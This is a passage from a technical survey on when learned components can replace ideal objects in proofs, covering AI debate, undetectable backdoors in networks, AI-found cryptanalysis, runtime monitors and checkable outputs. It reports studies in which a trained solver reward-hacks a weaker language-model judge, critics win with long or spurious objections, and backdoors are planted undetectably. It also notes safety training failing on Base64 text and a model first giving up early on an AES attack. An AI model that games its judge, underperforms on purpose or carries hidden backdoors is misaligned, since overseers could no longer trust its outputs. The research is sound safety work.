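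Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite this work for the claim that IP = PSPACE is false when computations have access to a black-box oracle. The claim is right for almost every oracle, but the two classes remain equal with an oracle that solves PSPACE problems. Human judgement isn't random, and nobody has shown that it resembles either kind of oracle. The result is still a good reason not to rely on a one-prover theorem when the judge is a person.

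Two debaters do better. *The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE* (Russell and Sundaram, 1993) shows that, with every oracle, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE if the judge can read the whole debate. With a random oracle, this fails if the judge can read only n^k bits for some fixed k. In the paper's counterexample, the crucial question to the oracle is longer than n^k bits, so the debaters can't tell the judge what to ask.

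*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that a judge can settle any PSPACE problem by inspecting only O(log n) bits of a debate. Suppose one debater, Alice, writes out the value of every gate in a circuit with a million gates. If a value is wrong, her opponent, Bob, can identify the gate in 20 bits, and the judge reads three more bits to check it. The theorem assumes that the judge knows how the circuit works. If the disputed step is a human verdict on a ten-page contract, someone has to read the ten pages. The paper lists human judgement and opaque judges, such as language models, among its open problems.

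### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Writing out a complete argument may be impractical, so in a recursive debate Alice gives details only for the part that Bob attacks. Bob then has to know which part is wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a number x that is the product of two huge primes. Alice claims that x is prime, and both debaters know from a fast test that it isn't. But Alice can divide the possible factors up to the square root of x into ten ranges and claim that each range contains no factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but to find out which, he would have to factor x, and RSA is secure only if that is hard. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem, and Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments had also appeared in experiments.

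In prover–estimator debate, Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only has to give probabilities for them. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and earns a reward in proportion to the error she exposes. In the example, Bob can say that each range is 90% likely to contain no factor. Alice can't find the false claim either, so she will probably pick a true one, where Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. The debate continues with the chosen subclaim, and at the last level the judge decides whether the final subclaim is true.

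The main theorem makes two assumptions about honest arguments. Alice must be able to answer every subclaim that comes up, and the argument must be ρ-stable. Stability means that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, even if the errors are correlated. Suppose four subclaims are true and the conclusion needs at least three of them. It takes two errors to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 2. If the conclusion needs all of 100 true subclaims, ρ is 100, because an error in one randomly chosen subclaim makes each subclaim wrong with probability only 1/100 but always overturns the conclusion.

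Let d be the number of levels, q the number of subclaims at each level and n the length of the question. If each assumption holds for a share of at least 1 − γ of questions, then on at least 1 − 2γ of them an honest Alice expects to earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. Conversely, for every strategy of Alice's there is a Bob who keeps her average reward to at most

Pr[Alice's answer is right]/ρ^(d+1) + η.

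This Bob is a circuit of size O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²) that can query Alice's strategy at each gate. The second bound doesn't require stability, so dishonest arguments lose on average even if they are unstable. However, the protocol also rejects correct arguments that are too unstable.

With these rewards, Alice does best by answering correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then responds almost as well as possible. If both assumptions fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly.

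The bound on Bob's size is polynomial in n but can be very large. With ρ = 2 and d = 5, an honest Alice earns 1/64. Penalising lying on 1% of questions then requires an η of about 1/6,400. With q = 4, the bound is about 1.7 × 10^13 times n, times a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The proof's procedure for constructing Bob needs the true answers, so training has to find him another way.

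The theorem is also hard to state correctly. The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because its definition of stability used conditional probabilities of subclaims. A version from July 2026 corrects it. The guarantee holds on average over a distribution of questions, so the judge can still be wrong about particular ones.

All these theorems define the judge's verdict on the final step as correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Alice's average reward to tell whether training has succeeded. A judge with systematic errors would give false answers that it favours the same reward as correct ones, so this test is only as reliable as the judge's verdicts.

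### Language models as judges

Human time is expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict the human verdict. Developers now often use language models as judges in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a stronger model trains against such a judge for many steps.

The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. In the baseline, the model wrote solutions, and its reward was the share of the judge's eight votes that accepted its answer. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which read the solution, argued against it and received the remaining share as its reward. They had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

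In the baseline, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted (reward hacking), so the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. With debate, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline, and didn't decline afterwards. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that result. A still weaker judge made reward hacking start sooner, but adding a round in which the solver answered the critic made up for this.

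These results depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. In preliminary experiments without a limit, critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues think that hacking the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training unless the rules restrict the players. They describe another 2026 experiment, by Wells and colleagues, in which solutions became more accurate but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections. A word limit also prevents a critic from fully explaining a complicated error, and no theorem establishes which limit is safe.

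Both experiments test whether honesty wins when debaters play well before the actual judge. The word limit improved honesty's chances, but it addressed only the weakness the researchers had noticed.

In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the judge influenced training only through its votes. A random oracle's past answers don't help predict its answers to new queries. But a trained judge's errors follow patterns, so a critic can learn from votes on some problems how to win on others. Limiting an adversary to queries therefore gives much less protection when it is querying a trained model.

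The theorems also assume an opponent who can recognise errors. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested this on programming and logic tasks, without training the debaters. A critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of five model pairs and made no difference for the other two. The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

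Carro, Mester and colleagues examined the judge more directly, with 507 people, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). In the main experiment, participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technical development, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. About half started with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a conversation with a single adviser arguing for one answer didn't help.

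Debate clearly improved these judges, but they still chose the true statement only 58% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Asking several people helped, and a weighted vote of their answers was right 65.3% of the time. The theorems assume a judge who is right about the final step every time.

Language models started with higher accuracy but didn't benefit consistently from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance. Panels of models did no better in any arrangement Carro and colleagues tried. The debaters had no training against these judges, so the experiment doesn't show how well people or models would judge under the pressure that Kenton and colleagues applied.

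An experiment from the original 2018 paper came closer to optimal play. Irving and colleagues trained a small network, the judge, to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels, and it was 59.4% accurate. Two players who saw the whole image then argued for different digits by revealing three pixels each. A search program with full access to the judge chose their moves. The honest player won 88.9% of the time, or 74.4% if the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance.

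So even a poor judge can support a fairly good debate against a strong liar. But some lies worked more often than others. For example, it was particularly easy to convince the judge that a 4 was a 9. No one could have predicted from the judge's accuracy on random pixels which lies would work once a player chose the pixels.

### Security games with a given predicate

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) applies cryptographic definitions to whole AI systems. It describes classifiers, chatbots and agents as an "AIOracle" with two procedures: LEARN, which produces a model from training data, and INFER, which uses the model to answer a prompt. The idealised object is a predicate φ, rather than the AIOracle, and φ determines whether an answer is helpful and harmless.

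The paper defines two games. In the completeness game, the system has to behave as expected with no attacker present. In the security game, an attacker tries to make it fail, and the definition specifies whether the attacker can see the model, insert material into its training data or tamper with its prompts. Villa and colleagues use these games to prove that current approaches to keeping training data confidential conflict with completeness.

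They also prove that a modular design is sound, meaning that a designer can split φ into φ₁ for helpfulness and φ₂ for harmlessness, handle each separately and combine the results. In a simple case, if at most 1% of answers violate φ₁ and at most 1% violate φ₂, then at most 2% violate one or both, even if the violations are correlated.

The theorem takes φ as given, but the paper acknowledges that nobody can define correctness or usefulness algorithmically for general-purpose systems. A developer who wants to measure violations must use a person or a trained classifier in place of φ. The 1% figures then describe what that judge accepts, and an attacker can look for answers the judge accepts but φ would reject.

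Some proofs go further and assume that safeguards fail independently. Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), proves that two safeguards for a marketplace of AI agents are independent in the random oracle model, but notes that an agent's behaviour may correlate them. If they were independent, a designer could multiply their error rates, so two safeguards that each miss 1% of violations would both miss only one in 10,000. A random oracle can make the cryptographic values in the two safeguards independent, but both safeguards deal with the same agent. Whatever defeats one may also defeat the other, as with Apple's two image hashes, and both could then miss as many as one violation in 100.

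## How much can testing and attempted attacks show about a learned component?

If a learned component passes three million tests on typical inputs, it probably fails on fewer than one typical input in a million. An attacker can still search for inputs on which it fails, and a dishonest trainer may have planted some that no efficient test can find. Attempted attacks by experts provide further evidence, but it is hard to say how much. In July 2026, researchers announced that an AI model had taken 60 hours to find a weakness in a signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review.

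### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a component fails on a share p of the inputs it meets in use, and a developer tests it on n inputs drawn independently from the same distribution. It passes every test with probability (1 − p)^n, or about e^-np, which is about 5% when np = 3. A developer who sees no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that

p ≤ 3/n.

If a component passes a thousand random tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. Even then, a service that answers 100 million requests a day could fail 100 times a day.

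Someone has to grade every answer, and a grader who overlooks half of the failures raises the bound from 3/n to 6/n. Separately, if some inputs are up to ten times as common in use as in the tests, the bound rises from 3/n to 30/n. The bound also applies only to the average failure rate over all inputs. If one input in 10,000 is of some unusual kind, three million tests include only about 300 of them, so the bound for that kind is 1%. Results can differ greatly between kinds of input, as NeuralHash's did between faces and other photos.

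Retraining a component until it passes the tests also weakens the bound. A version with a failure rate of 3/n has a 5% chance of passing all n tests by luck. If the developer tries 20 such versions, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes, and the developer would ship that one.

The probabilities in cryptographic proofs are much smaller. Confirming the 2^-97 bound for the hash commitment by testing would take about 5 × 10^29 tests.

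### Searching for failures

Now suppose the failure rate is exactly one in a million. An attacker who tries a million random inputs finds a failure with probability

1 − (1 − 10^-6)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%,

and three million attempts raise this to 95%. Random search therefore takes about as many attempts as the developer's tests did, and the attacker can reuse a single failure many times.

Guided search can find failures much faster than random testing. Suppose an input causes a failure only if 20 yes-or-no features all have the right values, which is true of about one random input in a million. If the component's output shows whether each change brings the input closer to failing, an attacker can correct one feature at a time and needs only about 20 attempts. Trained networks often provide this information, and Struppek and colleagues used it to force matches with NeuralHash.

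Random testing can miss a real failure, as Bak and Tran's work on aircraft advisories shows. They found no failure at high speed in 150 million random simulations, so by the formula above, fewer than one simulated encounter in 50 million should fail in this way. But their backward search found such a failure.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that even a cleverer test sometimes cannot find what random tests miss. In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get any application approved by altering it slightly. The bank wants to know whether the classifier contains a backdoor.

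If the bank can only submit inputs and read the answers, the company can hide a backdoor in any model. No polynomial-time test can tell the altered model from the original, or even find one input on which they differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of cryptography needs this assumption anyway. (Testing the answers also can't reveal the difference between the equivalent circuits in the GKR attack, only one of which lets a cheater prove false results.)

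The bank may also have the weights, and inspecting them could reveal that something is wrong with the model. For this case, Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger theorem about a much narrower class of networks, those with one hidden layer of random weights, where training changes only the output layer. No polynomial-time test can detect the backdoor in these networks, even with all the weights and the training data. For networks that use cosines, the proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case. For networks that use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, it assumes that nobody can efficiently detect a certain faint pattern in random-looking data (the sparse PCA problem).

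In both cases, the company follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. A proof that it ran the right program on the right data therefore wouldn't help the bank unless it also covered the random numbers.

The stronger theorem doesn't cover today's language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that it needs weights from a known random distribution, which pre-trained models don't have. Other researchers have used indistinguishability obfuscation to extend the result to arbitrary networks and language models, but such obfuscation is still impractical.

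*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that the trainer of certain deep networks knows a secret change that can be added to any input while leaving the output almost the same. This resembles a NeuralHash collision, in which two different inputs produce the same output. The proof applies when the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers roughly preserve distances, and the inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

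Even an inspector with unlimited computing power can barely tell the two kinds of network apart. If the first layer compresses n numbers to m, the inspector's advantage is on the order of √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. Honestly trained networks of this kind also contain pairs of inputs like the trainer's, so finding one would not prove tampering. But under standard assumptions about lattices, nobody without the secret can efficiently find a pair nearly as close as the trainer's. Whether or not the trainer is honest, these networks therefore have failures that no efficient test can find.

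Bogdanov and colleagues also identify a weakness in the 2022 result, which shows that the backdoor is hidden but not that it benefits its owner. In the cosine networks, someone without the secret key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

These theorems also limit the robustness verifiers discussed earlier. Suppose some training method always produced robust classifiers, and a dishonest trainer could undetectably alter the method so that every image had a misclassified neighbour. A sound verifier would never certify the altered classifiers. If it ran in polynomial time, it could almost never certify the robust ones either, because otherwise its results would distinguish them from the altered ones.

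### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A bank can't rely on further training to disable a backdoor it can't detect. The 2022 paper proves that any network can be rewritten, with only a small increase in size, so that further gradient descent doesn't change it at all.

Another idea is randomised smoothing, which works if the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a dishonest trainer can defeat it by corrupting the answers throughout the area around a chosen input. The noisy copies of that input then agree on the wrong answer, and the smoothing formula would certify it with a large radius.

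Their own method queries the network on random inputs, and the user works out the answer from its replies. Suppose, for example, that inputs are lists of numbers modulo a prime and that a linear function f gives the correct answer, so that f(a) + f(b) = f(a + b). The network is wrong on 1% of inputs, including an input x chosen by the attacker. The user picks a random r, asks the network about r and x − r, and adds the two answers. Each query on its own is uniformly random, so the probability that either answer is wrong is at most 2%, whatever x is. Repeating this with new values of r and taking the most common result reduces the error further.

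Goldwasser and colleagues proved versions of this for data whose correct labels are close to a linear function or a polynomial. For another class of functions, which includes shallow decision trees, they can produce an entire clean model. The theorems rely only on properties of the network that the user can check directly, but they require the correct labels to have a known structure. The paper shows that some assumption about the data is unavoidable. Nobody has identified a suitable structure for judgements such as whether a chatbot's answer is harmless, so the method doesn't yet apply to them.

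Researchers have also made backdoors harder to remove. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extended the 2022 approach to modern image classifiers. Bogdanov and colleagues note that the resulting backdoors withstood several defences applied after training.

### What surviving an attack is worth

Cryptographers can't test their way to a bound of 2^-128 either. They publish a design, let experts attack it for years, and gain confidence if the attacks fail. How much confidence they should gain depends on how likely the experts were to find a flaw. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all designs have a serious flaw and that experts find such a flaw with probability d. The probability that a surviving design is flawed is then

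(1 − d)/(2 − d).

This is about 9% if d is 90%, but 33% if d is 50%. In practice, nobody knows d.

HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, had survived two rounds of review in a NIST competition. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the Claude Mythos Preview model had found a better attack for about $100,000. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would make an attack possible, but they hadn't determined whether anyone could find such a symmetry. The model did, although one of the two AI agents working on the idea had at first rejected it as infeasible. The person guiding them wasn't an expert in lattice cryptography.

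The estimated number of operations needed to recover a key for HAWK-256, the smallest version, fell from 2^64 to 2^38. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) put the running time at 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The attack was still impractical against larger keys, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to regain its intended security, which would have removed much of its appeal. The attack came before anyone had deployed HAWK, and the competition is meant to catch such flaws early. Even so, the attack suggests that two years of public review can miss a flaw that a determined attacker could find within days.

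*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) comes close to measuring d for AI attackers. It tested five models on 49 schemes with known practical attacks, and each model broke between 32 and 42 of them. These results may overstate d for unknown flaws, because human experts had already found these attacks and the models may have remembered some of them. In many cases, though, the models found a different route from the known attack.

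The models also attacked 142 schemes for which the researchers knew of no practical attack. Each model broke between 6 and 12 of them at full strength. Two models independently found a way to recover the full 128-bit key of SpoC, an encryption scheme from another NIST competition. Many of the 142 schemes had been eliminated early from competitions and had received little expert attention afterwards, and a scheme can have no known attacks simply because nobody has seriously tried to break it.

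Failed attacks by AI are hard to interpret for a similar reason. When Anthropic first asked Claude to improve existing attacks on the AES cipher, it barely tried because it assumed there was nothing left to find in such a well-studied cipher. After a researcher urged it on, it sped up the best attack of its type on a version with 7 of the 10 rounds by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack still takes far too much computation to run, and it doesn't break full AES. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) describes the same tendency to give up when earlier papers say an approach won't work.

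A failed attack is therefore more informative if the attackers report how hard they tried. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a new group of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), asks AI companies to publish what they attempted, which systems resisted, and how much effort they put into each. The paper assesses a quantum attack, discovered by AI, on lattices with extra algebraic structure. Against the NIST standards that use such lattices, the attack needs vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which were already impractical.

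The AI found no better attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthened the theory behind them. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence that these systems are secure. The evidence also supports the security of Peikert and Shiehian's lattice-based hash functions, which rely on plain LWE. The theorem about undetectable backdoors in cosine networks assumes that problems on unstructured lattices are hard, so the same evidence makes it more likely that those backdoors are undetectable.

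Other systems did less well. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that the weaknesses they had found in deployed cryptography were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. Years of use and study had evidently not exposed them publicly. The companies said there was no immediate threat, but they plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027. They haven't published their methods or named the affected systems, so outsiders can't yet judge how much scrutiny those systems had survived.

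The definition of security doesn't need to change, because it already covers every efficient algorithm, including an AI model. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) argues that the question is whether the assumptions behind particular schemes remain credible as attackers improve. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, makes a related point. She thinks confidence should come from withstanding rigorous scrutiny and adapting to new discoveries, because an absence of attacks is not enough. (She co-founded a company that sells encryption products.)

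### AI as an auditor of proofs

The HAWK attack was easy to check because anyone could run it. The AES attack needed too much computation to run, and two researchers took nearly a month to confirm what the model had found in a week. Proofs are also slow to check. *ShannonProver* (2026) quotes the cryptographer Shai Halevi's remark from two decades ago that "we generate more proofs than we carefully verify".

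AI models now find some errors in cryptographic proofs. One of the models that Fluri and colleagues tested found an attack on KINDI, a post-quantum encryption scheme, that exposed a mistake in the scheme's published security proof. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini model found a fatal gap in the proof of a cryptographic paper's main theorem. Two outside experts confirmed the gap, and the paper's authors added a warning to the paper. The model had also raised less relevant objections, so the experts still had to decide which ones mattered.

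A computer-checked proof avoids gaps in reasoning, but it may prove the wrong statement. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) translates 50 published theorems into a formal language. Researchers reviewed the translations by hand, but AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of them. In 7 other cases, the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. Similarly, the formal statement of a verified theorem about a learned component may not describe the deployed system.

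### Comparing a hash function with a network

When engineers use SHA-256 in place of a random oracle, they rely on its long record of surviving attacks. A trained network usually has a much weaker record.

| | SHA-256 | A typical trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Fixed and public | Often secret, and changes with retraining |
| Time under attack | More than 20 years | Often months |
| Intended behaviour | Stated goals, such as collision resistance | Often no exact statement |
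| Checking a successful attack | Compare two hashes | Often needs a person or another model to judge |
| Measuring progress | Number of steps broken | No agreed scale |

The last row matters because cryptanalysts can attack weakened versions of a hash function or cipher and measure how the work required grows as the versions get stronger. According to Fluri and colleagues, the best known attacks on AES take about 2^16 operations for five rounds, 2^40 for six and 2^100 for seven, while the full cipher has at least ten. For SHA-256, the June attack reached 38 of the 64 steps. In November, *Free State Words, Claws and Lists* (2026) reported a collision attack on 39 steps, partly based on work by AI coding agents. Users can see that attacks are advancing and that 25 steps remain. A smaller network isn't a weakened version of a larger one in this sense, because the larger one may have failures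 that the smaller one lacks.

Retraining makes past evidence less useful, but not always worthless. Suppose a classifier fails on at most a share p of inputs, and its retrained version gives a different answer on a share δ. The new version fails on at most a share p + δ. A developer can estimate δ by comparing the two versions' outputs, without checking which are correct. The bound is useful when δ is small, but an attacker would concentrate on the inputs where the two versions disagree.

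Publishing a network and freezing its weights would give attackers a fixed target and time to study it, but its users would still need to state what counts as a failure. The prototype aircraft networks come unusually close to meeting both conditions, because researchers have studied the same networks for years, with written properties to check and a precise definition of a collision.

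## What evidence would justify putting a learned component in the ideal object's place?

A learned component can replace an ideal object if its users can show that it has every property the proof relies on, and that the theorem still holds despite any remaining errors. Small errors add up over many uses, so few networks can meet this standard when a single mistake would break the system. It is often easier to redesign the system so that it stays safe when the network is wrong.

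### The argument in four steps

The successful replacements in cryptography suggest a general procedure:

1. List every property of the ideal object that the proof uses.
2. Prove the theorem again from those properties alone, without mentioning the ideal object.
3. Give evidence that the component has each property on the inputs it will meet, including inputs that an attacker chooses.
4. Carry the remaining error into the conclusion.

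People easily overlook properties in the first step. For example, a proof that assumes a faultless judge also assumes that the judge never tires and that long arguments don't sway it.

Research on conversations between people and language models shows how one step can succeed without another. In 2025, Zhang and Sedoc treated the person in such a conversation as the verifier in an interactive proof. As *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains, their guarantees require a verifier who can confirm valid answers and spot errors before reaching a fixed limit of fatigue. A language model in the person's place may not meet this condition, because near the limit of its competence it can reject good arguments and accept bad ones. *Trust but Verify* therefore doesn't claim the theorem's guarantees, and only measures whether the model's verdicts separate reliable answers from unreliable ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation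 as Interactive Proof* (2026) instead changes the theorem so that it allows verifier failures, bounds them separately, and no longer needs the rounds of conversation to be independent.

Other researchers have also reduced what a proof requires of its oracle. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a single-prover proof system for computations that query an oracle. The system still works if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong.

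### Adding up the errors

Suppose a system calls an ideal object O up to q times, and a developer replaces O with a real component f. Assume that on every call, whatever came before, the probability of any set of possible answers differs by at most ε between f and O.

We can compare two copies of the system, one with O and one with f, with all other random choices the same. As long as their answers have agreed so far, both copies make the same next call. We can draw the two answers together so that they rarely differ. If O would answer yes with probability 0.7 and f with probability 0.699, we pick one number uniformly at random between 0 and 1. O answers yes if the number is below 0.7, and f answers yes if it is below 0.699. Each then answers yes with the right probability, and they differ only if the number falls between 0.699 and 0.7, which happens with probability 0.001.

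On each call, the copies therefore separate with probability at most ε, and over q calls with probability at most qε. If they never separate, they end the same way. So

Pr[failure with f] ≤ Pr[failure with O] + qε.

With q = 10,000 and ε = 0.001, the added term is 10, and since no probability exceeds 1, the bound guarantees nothing. To keep the added term to 0.001, ε can be at most 10^-7, and supporting that by random testing alone would take about 30 million tests without an error.

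Some systems come close to the bound. If a single error causes failure and each call errs independently with probability 0.001, the system fails within 10,000 calls with probability 1 − 0.999^10,000, or about 99.995%.

### Average and worst-case error

A network with fixed weights often gives the same answer every time it is given the same input. If the ideal answer is fixed too, the network's error rate on that input is either 0 or 1. An error rate of 0.001 is then an average over a collection of inputs, so it is a poor guide to how often the network will fail when an attacker finds one bad input and submits it 10,000 times.

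Attackers often know which kinds of input a learned component is likely to handle badly. Villa and colleagues describe how safety training can fail on less common languages or on text in Base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The model may understand such a request even though its safety training covered mostly plain English. A filter with the same weakness could have a low average error and still miss nearly every harmful request written in Base64.

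This is why ε must hold for the worst input, given everything that has happened so far. Holding on average is enough only if the system controls the distribution of inputs, as when a user replaces a chosen input with uniformly random queries and combines the answers.

A narrower property sometimes allows a better bound. If a safety proof only needs a judge never to accept a false claim, ε doesn't have to count true claims that the judge rejects. A system may also tolerate several errors. For example, if a system fails only when more than 30 of 10,000 answers are wrong, and each answer is wrong with probability at most 0.001, whatever came before, the chance of failure is below one in ten million. The general bound gave no guarantee for the same q and ε. The errors need not be independent, because the condition limits how much earlier errors can raise the probability of later ones.

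### Checking every output

Much weaker evidence about a network is enough if the system can check each answer before using it. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, trained networks to give an answer together with a proof of it. A verifier, an ordinary program that people write and analyse, then accepts or rejects the answer. For every input and every possible prover, the verifier accepts any given wrong answer with probability at most s, its soundness error.

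They tested this on greatest common divisors. To prove that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, the network supplies the numbers −1 and 3, because

84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6.

The verifier checks this sum and that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 must also divide the sum, so none can be larger than 6. No sum of this form equals the wrong answer 3, because every such sum is a multiple of 6. The verifier never accepts a wrong answer, so s is 0.

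| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Even the best of these networks failed to prove 4% of its answers, and most of those answers were correct. A user would have to try again or compute the answer another way. The network that gave no proofs was right slightly more often, but its users couldn't tell which answers were wrong.

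With a verifier, s replaces ε in the calculation. If an interactive verifier repeats its check until s is 2^-40, the chance that it accepts at least one of 10,000 wrong answers is below 10^-8.

The guarantee doesn't cover how often the network will produce a proof. Amit and colleagues proved that one of their training methods yields a network that nearly always produces one, but only under assumptions that don't hold for deep networks in general. Each task also needed its own network. The greatest obstacle is that the verifier needs an exact definition of a correct answer, which exists for greatest common divisors but which nobody has written for harmless advice.

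### Falling back on a simpler controller

For machines that move, engineers can check whether each command leaves a safe course of action. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a design that combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one controls the machine.

Suppose a robot is moving towards a wall 5 metres away at 4 metres per second. Its brakes reduce its speed by 2 metres per second every second, so it needs 4²/(2 × 2) = 4 metres to stop. A learned controller outputs a command to continue at 4 metres per second for another half second. The robot would then be 3 metres from the wall, too close to stop, so the monitor rejects the command and brakes.

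The monitor allows a command only if the robot could still stop safely afterwards. So if the robot can stop safely at the start, it always can, whatever the learned controller proposes. The theorem holds regardless of the network's error rate.

The original Simplex design needs an advance proof that the backup controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this proof with checks while the system runs, and proves that the system is still safe. Both controllers can then be neural networks. In one case study, a system with neural network controllers provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands. By contrast, the verified properties of the ACAS Xu networks covered only one advisory at a time.

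This safety reduces performance or requires more computing time. Engineers have to design the switching rule for each system. As *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains, they can calculate in advance where the backup controller can still recover. Checking the rule then takes little computation, but the calculated region may be much smaller than the real one, in which case the monitor will often intervene unnecessarily. Engineers can instead prove each step safe as the system runs, but the system must then do this work when it has to react quickly. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes attempts to reduce unnecessary switching by letting the safe and learned parts share information.

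The theorem also depends on the robot's brakes. On a wet floor, they might slow it by only 1.5 metres per second every second, and it would need 5.3 metres to stop. The monitor would then classify the robot as safe when it was already too close to the wall to stop in time. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) warns that formally verified controllers can behave unsafely if their model of the system is inaccurate.

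### Using predictions without relying on them

Researchers in algorithms with predictions design algorithms that perform well when a prediction is accurate and have a proven limit on how badly they perform when it is wrong. In a standard example, someone needs a machine for an unknown number of days and can rent it for £1 a day or buy it for £100.

Without any prediction, a good rule is to rent for 99 days and buy on day 100. If the need ends before day 100, the rule costs the least possible. Otherwise it costs £199 when the lowest possible cost is £100, so it always costs less than twice the minimum.

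Suppose a network predicts whether the machine will be needed for at least 100 days. Someone who trusts it completely might buy the machine on the first day and never use it again, paying 100 times the lowest possible cost. If the network wrongly predicts short use, they could keep renting forever.

A compromise is to buy on day 50 if the network predicts long use and on day 200 if it predicts short use. If the network is right, the cost is at most 1.49 times the best possible. The worst case is a wrong prediction of short use, which can make the buyer pay £299 instead of £100. Manish Purohit, Zoya Svitkina and Ravi Kumar analysed this method in 2018. For any λ between 0 and 1, their rule costs at most 1 + λ times the best possible when the prediction is right and 1 + 1/λ times when it is wrong.

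| Rule | Worst ratio if the prediction is right | Worst ratio if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the prediction | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| λ = 1/2 | 1.49 | 2.99 |
| λ = 1/10 | 1.09 | 10.99 |
| Trust it completely | 1 | No limit |

The method in the last column requires no evidence about the network. But gaining more from good predictions means accepting a weaker guarantee when they are bad. The method also requires an algorithm that works tolerably without predictions, and nobody has such an algorithm for many of the tasks people give to neural networks.

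Learned Bloom filters offer a similar guarantee, but only against missing a member and not against false positives.

### Proofs about a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world, not only its outputs. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

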